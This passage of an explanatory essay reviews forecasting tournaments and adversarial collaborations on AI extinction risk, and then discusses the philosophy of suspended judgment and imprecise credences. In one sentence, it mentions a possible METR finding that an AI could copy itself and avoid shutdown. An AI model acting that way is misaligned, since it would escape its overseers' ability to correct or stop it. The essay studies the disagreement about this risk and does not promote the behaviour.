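The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The organisers gave them background information on each topic, including earlier expert estimates where there were any. Participants explained their forecasts in writing, worked on them in teams, and later exchanged arguments with the other group. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for distant dates they also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

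Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds even among the most active participants.

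Participants may have argued about AI less than four months of discussion would suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for comments on a forecast and forgetting the reasoning behind it by the time they arrived. A third said that the two groups began to exchange arguments only after months of work, when people were putting in less effort.

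The experts were also an unusual group. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure comes from 29 AI experts, some of whom may have accepted the case for AI risk years earlier. Giving participants more to read can't remove this selection effect, which Trammell described.

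The way people express small probabilities may account for some of the gap. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in so many") than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought superforecasters and experts would be less prone to this, which seems likely. But if the question's format affected them even slightly, two people who both thought extinction "possible but very unlikely" could have written down quite different numbers.

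### Which group was more accurate?

People can become more accurate without agreeing, or agree on something false. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks because it takes so long to find out who was right. The best available substitute is to score the same people on questions that can be answered sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

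Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

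However, the experts did better on AI. Both groups underestimated how fast it would improve, but the experts had assigned two to four times as much probability to the outcomes that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
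| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, but there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps the experts tended to expect fast technological change and happened to be closer on AI. Four questions about AI are too few to rule this out, particularly as a single advance in language models could raise all four results.

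The institute also checked whether participants who did well on the 38 questions had different views about the risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The scores would therefore be very little help to a novice who wanted to use them to choose between 0.38% and 3%, as Goldman recommends doing with track records. We also can't tell from the scores whether the months of discussion made people more accurate, because that would require a similar group who made the same forecasts without discussing them.

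### Eight weeks of reading about AI

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants in the tournament had never fully absorbed the arguments about AI. He thought a couple of months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" was probably too little, even for a smart person. The institute had already tried something more intensive in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

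The participants were 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament) and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who had studied the subject. The sceptics read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy. This foundation, which is concerned about AI risk, also paid for the project. Most of the sceptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

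At the beginning and end, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics: median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics: mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics: range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
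| Concerned group: median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group: mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned group: range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, so the concerned group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times. The sceptics' mean moved slightly further away.

Going from 0.10% to 0.12% is equivalent to seeing a single piece of evidence that was about 1.2 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't, which is very weak evidence for 80 hours of work. The concerned group's change was equivalent to seeing evidence about 1.3 times as likely if no catastrophe was coming as if one was.

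Not all of these small changes came from the arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take AI more seriously. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this political reaction was the reason, and only one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Of the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

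Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group of people who followed the news for two months without doing the reading, so it is unclear exactly how much of the change the project caused. They also chose people who disagreed strongly. The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament, where they had already heard at least some of the case against their view, so anyone easily persuaded by those arguments was unlikely to qualify. Only the sceptics had a reading list, so we don't know from this project what 80 hours with the best sceptical writing would have done to the concerned group.

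### Looking for the source of the disagreement

One of the four explanations Rosenberg and colleagues tested was that the groups hadn't understood each other. At the end, the researchers asked all the participants for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' summaries of the case for concern closely resembled what the concerned group said, and the concerned group was similarly good at summarising the sceptics' case. For instance, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for lower risk. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its force. Still, the summaries are moderate evidence that a lack of reading or listening wasn't the main problem.

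Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they might agree once it was clear what had happened. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in more depth. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't.

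The researchers judged how useful a crux was by how much each answer would change a person's estimate and how likely that answer was. Suppose someone concerned about AI puts the risk at 25%, and thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate should rise to 29.7%, because the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current one (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, also means that a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%.

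For a typical pair, with one person from each group, the answer to the METR question would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%, even though it was one of the best questions the participants could find. No one asked how people would react if several cruxes turned out the same way, and other questions might have worked better. Familiar topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, did worse than one might expect from how much people argue about them.

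The groups' expectations for the more distant future explained more. Both were confident that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow, including when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances to a wider set of bad outcomes, including human extinction, the loss of half the population, and widespread misery, occurring over the next thousand years. The median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group.

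The groups disagreed about more than dates or whether a few people would survive. When they estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. They also disagreed about what goals AI systems would develop and how well society would respond to the danger.

The last explanation was that the groups had different general views of the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, and wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated before they gave it much weight. Someone who distrusts such arguments won't become much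 more worried by reading another one, even if they understand it perfectly.

### Readers and audiences

Other evidence comes from people who chose to follow a debate about takeoff. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated the subject online. Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff, while Christiano expected a more gradual one. A reader of one instalment asked others to rate their views from 1 (agreeing with Christiano) to 9 (agreeing with Yudkowsky). Among the 35 people who replied, the mean rose from 5.2 before reading to 6.1 afterwards, and the median from 5 to 7.

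This change is larger than the institute found in either of its projects, but it is poor evidence that people had learned whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right. The respondents had chosen to read a long, technical exchange and then answer a poll about it. They seem to have given both ratings after reading, so the first rating relied on memory. One reader remarked that Christiano had made almost no arguments in that instalment, while Yudkowsky had made many, and people often move towards whoever has just argued at length. Another reader described a better way to respond. This reader thought the new arguments made Yudkowsky's position look a little stronger, but had expected them to be more convincing, and concluded that their overall opinion should move away from his.

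Yudkowsky had also debated Robin Hanson on stage at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. The motion was that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against it. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it.

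Hanson called this a "win" and added that contrarians usually win such debates. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* noticed a bigger problem, that 20 people who voted at the beginning didn't vote at the end. If 13 of them had supported Yudkowsky and seven Hanson, the result would have been the same without anyone changing their mind.

The debaters hadn't converged either. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about takeoff on a shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts and a transcript of the stage debate in more than 700 pages. Few people can have spent more time on each other's arguments about the subject, yet they were still on opposite sides in 2011.

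Field's experiment, described in the previous section, randomly assigned what people read, but the passages were very short. Participants in the adversarial collaboration read much more, but without random assignment. To find out how reading affects people's estimates, a researcher would need to give weeks of material from both sides to a randomly chosen group and unrelated material to everyone else.

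### Is reading pointless if people still disagree?

One reading of these results is that studying the debate has little value. Karger and colleagues say that the lack of movement in the tournament would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of this explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their peers would change their minds. Relying on peers could be sensible, but it could also mean that people were following their side.

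However, a lasting gap between estimates doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Suppose two people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%, and both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to about 1% and the second to about 77%. They have responded to the evidence in the same way, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. New evidence brings people's estimates closer when one of them had already taken it into account and the other hadn't, or when there is so much of it that their starting points hardly matter, but nobody has that much evidence about AI in 2100.

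The participants in the adversarial collaboration did not converge, but they did learn where they disagreed. The debate can therefore still be worth reading, even if it is unlikely to produce agreement. A reader who knows that both groups expected very capable AI this century can spend less time on whether it will arrive, and more on how quickly it would overtake people and how much weight a long theoretical argument deserves. These are close to the points that McCluskey wished he had been able to debate.

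Reading can also help people decide whom to trust. Alexander had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33% before he saw the tournament's results, and he lowered it to between 20% and 25% because of them. He says he might have lowered it further if he hadn't read McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments, which he found weak. A reader who found those arguments strong could have moved further towards the superforecasters.

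For some decisions, the remaining disagreement matters less than you would expect from the gap between people's estimates. When the institute asked participants after the tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different risks to humanity, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

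The owner of the small firm had expected a weekend of reading to change their credence of 0.10 considerably. If they reacted only as strongly as the typical participant in the adversarial collaboration, they would end up at about 0.12 or 0.08. The participants started with firmer opinions and were estimating the chance of a catastrophe rather than a fast takeoff, so a newcomer might well move further. But at either 0.12 or 0.08, the owner should still buy the precaution that costs 1 unit, so the reading would not change that decision. If the precaution cost 2 units, it would be worth buying at 0.12 but not at 0.08, so even this small change would determine whether to buy it.

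## What suspending judgment is and how it differs from a probability

After hearing that people can study AI risk for 80 hours and hardly change their estimates, someone might prefer not to give an estimate. Suppose four guests at the friend's dinner say they suspend judgment about whether takeoff will be fast. Ruth will read about it at the weekend and then make up her mind. Tom would like to know the answer but doesn't plan to read anything or reach a view. Omar followed the debate for years, decided that nobody can tell, and stopped thinking about it. Lena doesn't care. All four are neutral in some sense, but philosophers disagree about which of them are suspending judgment.

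### Who is suspending judgment?

Suspending judgment requires more than lacking a belief, since a rock has no beliefs about AI but doesn't suspend judgment about it. Jane Friedman thinks it also requires an attitude towards a question. Her first reason is grammatical. We say that Ruth believes *that* takeoff will be fast, but that she suspends judgment about *whether* it will be. Her second reason, from *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (Friedman 2024), is that people can suspend judgment on a question without understanding all its possible answers. Someone who has never heard of sulphur can suspend judgment about what the earth's core is made of, even though they can't consider the possibility that it's sulphur.

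Friedman claims in *Why Suspend Judging?* that people suspend judgment on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. She counts someone as inquiring if the question is on their agenda, even if they are doing nothing about it. For example, a detective who has run out of leads on how a thief escaped from a building can still be curious about it, and Friedman says the detective is still suspending judgment. She supports the link between inquiring and suspending judgment with the question of what colour Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari was. Once you know that he didn't have one, it makes no sense to keep wondering about the colour or to suspend judgment about it.

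So on Friedman's account, Tom is suspending judgment even if he never opens a book. Lena isn't, because she has no interest in the answer. Friedman asks why anyone would make the effort to keep a question in mind if they didn't care about it. Omar is suspending judgment only if he would still like to know. Someone can refuse to look further and still be suspending judgment, unless they have also lost all interest in the question.

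In *Friedman on suspended judgment* (2018), Michal Masny rejects Friedman's link between suspending judgment and inquiry. Friedman thinks inquiring into a question conflicts with knowing the answer because inquiring involves suspending judgment. Masny argues that, by the same reasoning, we could conclude that inquiring involves being curious. But a mildly depressed police detective who has seen hundreds of bicycle thefts can do his best to find the thief without being at all curious about who it is.

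Masny tentatively proposes that a person suspends judgment about a claim when they neither believe nor disbelieve it, believe that they are in this state, and intend to judge whether the claim is true. He adds the intention because of cases like Ada's. Five minutes before her flight is due to leave, Ada says she is suspending judgment about whether it will be late. An official then announces an hour-long repair, but she says she is still suspending judgment. She is clearly making a mistake, which Masny thinks the first two conditions can't explain. If suspending judgment includes an intention to judge, her mistake is failing to carry it out.

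Ruth meets Masny's conditions, but Tom, Omar and Lena don't, because none of them intends to reach a view. Masny also thinks it is inappropriate to suspend judgment on a question you believe nobody can answer, just as it is inappropriate to intend to jump across the English Channel. This is a serious problem for his account, because many people would say the best reason to suspend judgment on a question is that nobody can answer it.

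Matthew McGrath thinks the trouble comes from using one name for several ways of being neutral. In *Being Neutral*, he says that to suspend judgment is to put it off, as a child might save a piece of cake for later. To refrain from judgment is to leave it unmade on purpose, with or without a plan to return to it. To be agnostic is to have a degree of confidence too low for belief and too high for disbelief. McGrath distinguishes all three from inquiring. His *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?* gives the example of a baseball umpire deciding whether a pitch was a strike. The umpire is inquiring but isn't putting off judgment, because he is trying to make one now.

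A medical case shows why the difference between putting off judgment and being agnostic matters. You have had suspicious skin spots several times, and they were always harmless. New ones appear, and your doctor orders a test that will settle the matter in a few days. The test is a good reason to wait before making up your mind, but not to be less confident that the spots are harmless. If you were 95 per cent sure before the doctor ordered the test, you should still be 95 per cent sure while you wait.

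You can also have reason to be agnostic without having reason to put off your judgment. Suppose you are reading the only record of whether a political leader ordered the torture of a prisoner, and an official is about to destroy it. You have no reason to wait, since you will never have better evidence. But if the record leaves it about 50 per cent likely that the leader gave the order, you should be agnostic.

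This distinction makes part of the read-first norm more reasonable. The prospect of better evidence gives Ruth a good reason to put off making up her mind until she has read the experts, but no reason to give up her current credence of 0.10. People who say "don't form a view until you've read the literature" may be asking her only to wait, which she can do while still having a credence.

Verena Wagner goes further than McGrath in allowing different kinds of suspension. Her *Committing to Indecision* (2024) begins with people who are merely undecided, such as an amateur astronomer who has read several theories about what came before the Big Bang and hasn't settled on one. Wagner thinks that to suspend judgment, a person must also commit to being undecided, and that people can do this in three ways.

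A physicist suspends judgment agnostically when she concludes, after decades of research, that science will never find out what came before the Big Bang. She treats being undecided as the result of her inquiry and stops looking. A juror suspends judgment as a precaution when she has heard one of four witnesses and resolves to stay undecided until she has heard them all. The third kind, hypothetical suspension, doesn't require being undecided. A lay judge who believes what he heard on an illegally obtained recording can reason about the defendant's guilt as if he didn't believe it. A reader with a firm opinion on takeoff could do the same while reading an opponent's book.

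| | Friedman | Masny | McGrath | Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth will read, then decide | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends, if she has committed to waiting |
| Tom is curious but has no plans to read or decide | Suspends | Doesn't | Refrains | Is merely undecided |
| Omar thinks nobody can tell and has closed the question | Doesn't, if he has lost all interest | Doesn't | Refrains | Suspends |
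| Lena doesn't care | Doesn't | Doesn't | Refrains | Is at most undecided |

Ruth is the only one whom all four philosophers could describe as suspending judgment. Some of the disagreement is about how to use a word, and the friend at dinner doesn't have to settle it. But the friend needs to know whether a guest means "I'll decide later", "nobody can tell" or "I don't want to spend time on this", because different things could show each position to be mistaken.

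For example, Omar might be right to be undecided but wrong to stop looking for an answer. Wagner judges these separately. The evidence so far may favour no answer, but closing the question is a mistake if the stakes are high and more research could help. If Omar advises a government on AI, that mistake could have serious consequences. He should also be ready to reopen the question. A physicist, for instance, has a reason to start looking again when a colleague who had always shared her doubts is suddenly convinced by a new theory, even before she knows what the theory is.

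### Neutrality as an honest report

The best practical argument for remaining neutral is that nobody has time to study every disputed question. Studying 500 of them for one weekend each would take every weekend for almost ten years. Most people will therefore have no considered view on most disputes, and they can accurately say, "I haven't looked into it enough to take a side."

This defends people like Tom and Lena, who make no claim about what the evidence shows. Yudkowsky criticised a different kind of neutrality in a 2009 essay about "pretending to be Wise". One of his examples is a school principal who finds two children fighting and tells them it doesn't matter who started it. It does matter, especially to a child who was attacked. If the principal can't find out who started it, he should say so instead of presenting his ignorance as a sign that he is above childish quarrels.

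Yudkowsky distinguishes passing a neutral judgment from declining to spend more effort on a question. Someone who says the evidence for and against evolution is evenly balanced is making a definite and false claim about the evidence, while someone who says they would rather spend their time on other things is making no claim about it. He thinks both can be reasonable in some circumstances, but neither shows that a person is wiser than those who take sides. Judges regularly reach verdicts without losing their reputation for impartiality.

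A reader who knows little about takeoff is in a better position to decline the question than to judge it neutrally. To say that the arguments are evenly balanced, they would have to know what the arguments are, which is the same knowledge they would need to take a side. To decline, they only have to admit that they haven't read the arguments.

People can also choose neutrality for bad reasons. McGrath gives the example of a politician who suspends judgment on climate change, perhaps without realising why, to avoid pressure to do something that donors would dislike. An AI executive might find it just as convenient to be neutral about a risk that would require expensive precautions. Such motives don't show that the evidence favours either side, but they are a reason to ask whether the person has looked at it.

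### What people know when they don't know

In Yudkowsky's *I don't know* (2006), a friend asks him how many apples there are on a tree that neither of them has seen. He says between 10 and 1,000. The friend thinks "I don't know" would be a better answer, because people might mistake the guess for knowledge. Yudkowsky agrees that it is sometimes better to say "I don't know", but argues that it doesn't describe what a person thinks. If he had to bet on the number of apples, he would accept some odds and refuse others.

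The friend then asks for the name of a man outside. Yudkowsky doesn't know that either, but he says it probably isn't "Xpchtl Vaaaaaarax". If he had to guess, it would help to know that Michael is a common name and that more men than women have it. When two people both know this, "I don't know" can mean "I know nothing about it that you don't". That answer would be much less helpful to an alien who had to guess the man's name.

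The same is true of AI. Someone with no idea how fast takeoff will be can still be nearly certain that it won't begin and end next Tuesday. They may also know that a fast takeoff requires several conditions to hold. This makes some probabilities much more reasonable than others, even if it isn't enough to choose between 0.05 and 0.20.

Whether such rough knowledge is worth passing on depends on what the listener needs. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines being 95 per cent confident that a box weighs between 10 and 50 pounds. If somebody asks for its weight, "I don't know" may be a sensible reply. If they want to know whether it is under a courier's limit of 70 pounds, the commenter can helpfully say that it very probably is. If they would be killed over a failed delivery, the right answer is to tell them where to find the scales.

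The friend's worry about misleading people is still reasonable. Yudkowsky admits that saying "I don't know" to a boss may be a good way to stay out of trouble, but points out that this reason concerns the boss's reaction, not the evidence. The boss will also have to act on something, and may end up with a worse guess. But giving a range can mislead people too, as Yudkowsky's own guess about the apples shows. When commenters noted that zero would be a safer lower limit than 10, he replied that he had assumed an apple tree in bloom. Someone who heard only "10 to 1,000" wouldn't have known that.

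Yudkowsky recommends an "ignorance prior", which spreads probability evenly over all the possibilities, for questions on which he has no evidence at all. This works well for a die, which has six faces, but is harder to apply when people can divide the possibilities in different ways.

### Why suspended judgment is not a credence of 0.5

Suspending judgment about fast takeoff differs from giving it a credence of 0.5, halfway between certainty that it will happen and certainty that it won't. Suppose that takeoff will happen and must be fast, medium (taking months) or slow. A person can suspend judgment about all three. If this meant giving each a credence of 0.5, their credences would add up to 1.5, but they must add up to 1 because exactly one of the three will happen.

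A person unsure how fast AI takeoff will be could give each of three possible speeds a credence of 1/3. But if they add the possibility that takeoff never happens, an even split gives each of the four possibilities 1/4. If they ask only whether takeoff will be fast or not, their credence in fast takeoff rises to 1/2. They know no more about AI in one case than in another, so an even split can't be a neutral report of what they know, because it depends on how they divide the possibilities.

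Friedman argues in "Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief" (2013) that a person can suspend judgment on a claim while having a credence in it close to 0 or 1. If she is right, suspending judgment is not the same as having a credence in a middle range, such as 0.3 to 0.7. She starts from the principle that people may suspend judgment on an ordinary claim when they have no evidence for or against it. If you give each of ten unrelated claims of this kind a credence of 0.5, your credence that all ten are true should be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and your credence that at least one is true should be about 0.999. But you have no evidence for or against these combinations either, so it seems you may suspend judgment on them too, even though your credences in them are close to 0 and 1.

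Someone could reply that every credence between 0 and 1 counts as suspended judgment, and that belief requires certainty. Friedman answers that a person must sometimes have a credence of 0 in a claim and may still suspend judgment on it. For example, if an event will happen this year and is equally likely to happen at any instant, it will happen at an instant that had a probability of 0. Andrew del Rio objects in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) that her argument mixes two notions of rationality and two kinds of missing evidence. He thinks that once we separate them, the argument is either invalid or relies on implausible premises.

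Even if del Rio is right, he has defended only the view that having any credence short of certainty means suspending judgment. Few people use the words that way. On that view, someone who holds one ticket in a hundred-ticket lottery is suspending judgment about whether it will lose, and almost everyone is suspending judgment about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

McGrath has a simpler objection to the view that a middling credence is enough for suspended judgment. You might have a credence of 0.4 that your neighbour's middle name was Alfred, left over from a forgotten conversation, though you never think about it and don't want to find out. If the view were right, you would be suspending judgment on this and thousands of other trivial matters at every moment.

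So the reader who gives fast takeoff a credence of 0.10 may also be suspending judgment about it. They are suspending judgment on Friedman's account if they are interested in the answer, and on McGrath's if they are putting off making up their mind. They can consistently tell the friend, "I haven't made up my mind, but I'd say about one in ten."

### Using a range of credences

Some people feel they don't know enough to say even "one in ten". McGrath gives the example of a student who opens a neuroscience textbook for the first time and sees a question about which brain chemicals play a part in depression, followed by a whole chapter on the answer. McGrath thinks the student might feel silly having any degree of confidence at all. A less extreme option is an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The reader might give fast takeoff a range of 0.01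 to 0.40, and say that nothing they know favours one number in this range over the others.

In several papers, including "A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making" (2010), the philosopher James Joyce defends imprecise credences, arguing that vague evidence doesn't justify a precise one. If you know that a coin is fair, you have an excellent reason to give heads a credence of exactly 0.5. If you know only that somebody may have bent it, you have no reason to favour heads or tails, but you also have no reason to be that precise. Using 0.5 in both cases would hide the difference in your evidence.

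Joyce compares a person with an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each have a precise one. The person is confident only of what all the members agree on. Every member of the reader's committee thinks fast takeoff is less likely than not, so the reader can be confident of that. But members with a credence below 0.05 would reject the precaution that costs the firm 1 unit, and the others would buy it, so the committee doesn't agree on the purchase.

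This approach explains why small improvements don't always make hard comparisons easier. Suppose the reader can choose between winning £100 if takeoff is fast and winning £100 if they draw a marked ball from an urn of 100. A reader with a credence of exactly 0.10 should be indifferent if ten balls are marked and prefer the urn if eleven are. Few people's opinions about AI are that precise. A reader whose credence ranges from 0.01 to 0.40 would have no settled preference at ten or eleven, and would clearly prefer the urn only if more than 40 balls were marked.

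Ranges also have problems. Their limits are themselves precise numbers, and the reader may find it as hard to explain why the range stops at 0.40 rather than 0.41 as to explain a credence of 0.10. Defenders can reply that the limits are only approximate, like the edge of a forest on a map. A worse problem is that someone who expresses total ignorance with a range from 0 to 1 can't learn from evidence that would move a narrower range. Suppose some evidence is four times as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it won't. It would move a range of 0.01 to 0.40 to about 0.04 to 0.73, but it would leave a range of 0 to 1 unchanged, because no evidence of this kind can move a credence of 0 or 1.

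### Elga's two bets

A trader on a prediction market can show a range by setting different prices for buying and selling. A commenter on *I don't know* was willing to buy a contract on Hillary Clinton winning the 2008 election at 23 and sell it at 29. For a contract on someone being revived from cryonic freezing by 2040, the commenter's prices were 8 and 44. The wider gap showed other traders that the commenter was much less sure of the fair price. Another commenter objected that if the market price was 25, anyone should buy if they thought the chance was higher and sell if they thought it was lower.

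Adam Elga developed a stronger objection in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010). Let H be any claim in which a person has an imprecise credence. The person knows in advance that someone will offer them two bets, one immediately after the other.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Credences in H at which it is worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose 10 | Win 15 | Below 0.60 |
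| Bet B | Win 15 | Lose 10 | Above 0.40 |
| Both bets | Gain 5 | Gain 5 | All |

A person who takes both bets gains 5 whatever happens. Anyone with a single credence in H will take at least one of them, since bet A has a positive expected value for any credence below 0.60 and bet B for any credence above 0.40. For a person whose credence in H ranges from 0.10 to 0.80, the expected value of bet A goes from 12.5 at the bottom of the range to −5 at the top, and that of bet B goes from −7.5 to 10. It therefore seems they may refuse each bet, but if they refuse both, they turn down a certain gain of 5. Elga thinks that no rational person would do this, and that a theory that permits it must be wrong.

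With a range of 0.01 to 0.40, the reader wouldn't refuse both of these bets, because bet A is worth at least 5 at every credence in that range. But different stakes could lead the reader to refuse both. Suppose one bet on takeoff loses 30 if it is fast and wins 10 if it isn't, and the other wins 35 if it is fast and loses 5 if it isn't. Together they still gain 5 for certain. As the credence rises from 0.01 to 0.40, the expected value of the first bet falls from 9.6 to −6 and that of the second rises from −4.6 to 11, so the reader could refuse each for the same reason as before.

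Defenders of ranges can reply that the person should consider the two bets together. Every credence in the range favours taking both over taking neither, so before the first offer arrives, the person can rule out refusing both. Elga anticipated this reply and points out that once the person has turned down bet A, bet B offers exactly what it would have offered if A had never existed. He asks why they must accept B now if they would have been free to refuse it in that case.

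People facing hard choices may need to remember what they have already given up. Someone who can't rank a career in medicine against one in music might give up a good medical post for a musical one, then later give that up for a worse medical post. Each exchange seems permissible on its own, but together they leave the person worse off than before. People avoid this by taking account of their earlier choices, even though those choices don't change what the present offer is worth. If that is reasonable with careers, it could be reasonable with Elga's bets, and the problem isn't limited to imprecise credences.

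Another reply is that the person can pick one number from their range and act on it. This works only if they use the same number for both bets, since someone who acted on 0.70 for bet A and 0.20 for bet B would refuse both. But a person who always acts on the same number behaves like someone with a precise credence, so the range no longer affects what they do.

A defender of the range could accept this and say that it is only meant to describe what the evidence supports. A vague report can be accurate even if I'm uncertain how to act on it. Elga's bets show that a range can't guide action without a further rule, and philosophers have proposed several, but the bets don't show that a few articles about AI support a probability of exactly 0.10.

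### When learning widens the range

Learning something can also make people with imprecise credences less precise. Philosophers call this dilation. Suppose you toss a fair coin and cover it without looking. Your credence in heads is exactly 0.5, and your credence in some unrelated claim H ranges from 0.10 to 0.80. A friend who has seen the coin and knows whether H is true then tells you that either the coin landed heads and H is true, or it landed tails and H is false.

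If *c* is a credence in H, the chance that H and heads are both true is 0.5*c* and the chance that both are false is 0.5(1 − *c*). These add up to 0.5, so after hearing that the two match, your credence in heads should be 0.5*c* ÷ 0.5, which is *c*. It has gone from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.10 to 0.80. If your friend had said that the two didn't match, it would have become 1 − *c*, a range of 0.20 to 0.90. Either way, your credence in heads is no longer precise, and your credence in H is as vague as it was before.

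Critics find this absurd, because you knew before your friend spoke that any answer would make you vaguer about the coin. With precise credences, conservation of expected evidence rules out this kind of foreseeable change. Each number in the range still obeys that rule, even though the range as a whole widens predictably. For example, if your credence in H is 0.30, your credence in heads would move to either 0.30 or 0.70 with equal probability, and these average to the original 0.5.

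Joyce defends the result on the grounds that your friend has told you the coin landed heads if and only if H is true, so you should now be as unsure about heads as you are about H. Before that, you could rely on knowing that the coin was fair, but now you also have evidence about this particular toss, and you can't tell whether it favors heads or tails. This is a fair explanation of why the range widens, but the practical problem remains. Someone who has a bet on heads and judges bets by their worst case would pay the friend to keep quiet, as they would have paid the bystander at Ellsberg's urn.

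### One number and its resilience

You can also distinguish well-founded from poorly founded opinions by giving a precise credence and saying how easily it would change. Under *I don't know*, a commenter asks whether a probability of 1/6 for rolling a six really differs from a guess of 1/6 that there was once life on Mars. Yudkowsky answers that you should bet at the same odds in both cases. But how much evidence you already have determines how easily new evidence will change your credence, and therefore how useful it is to look for more.

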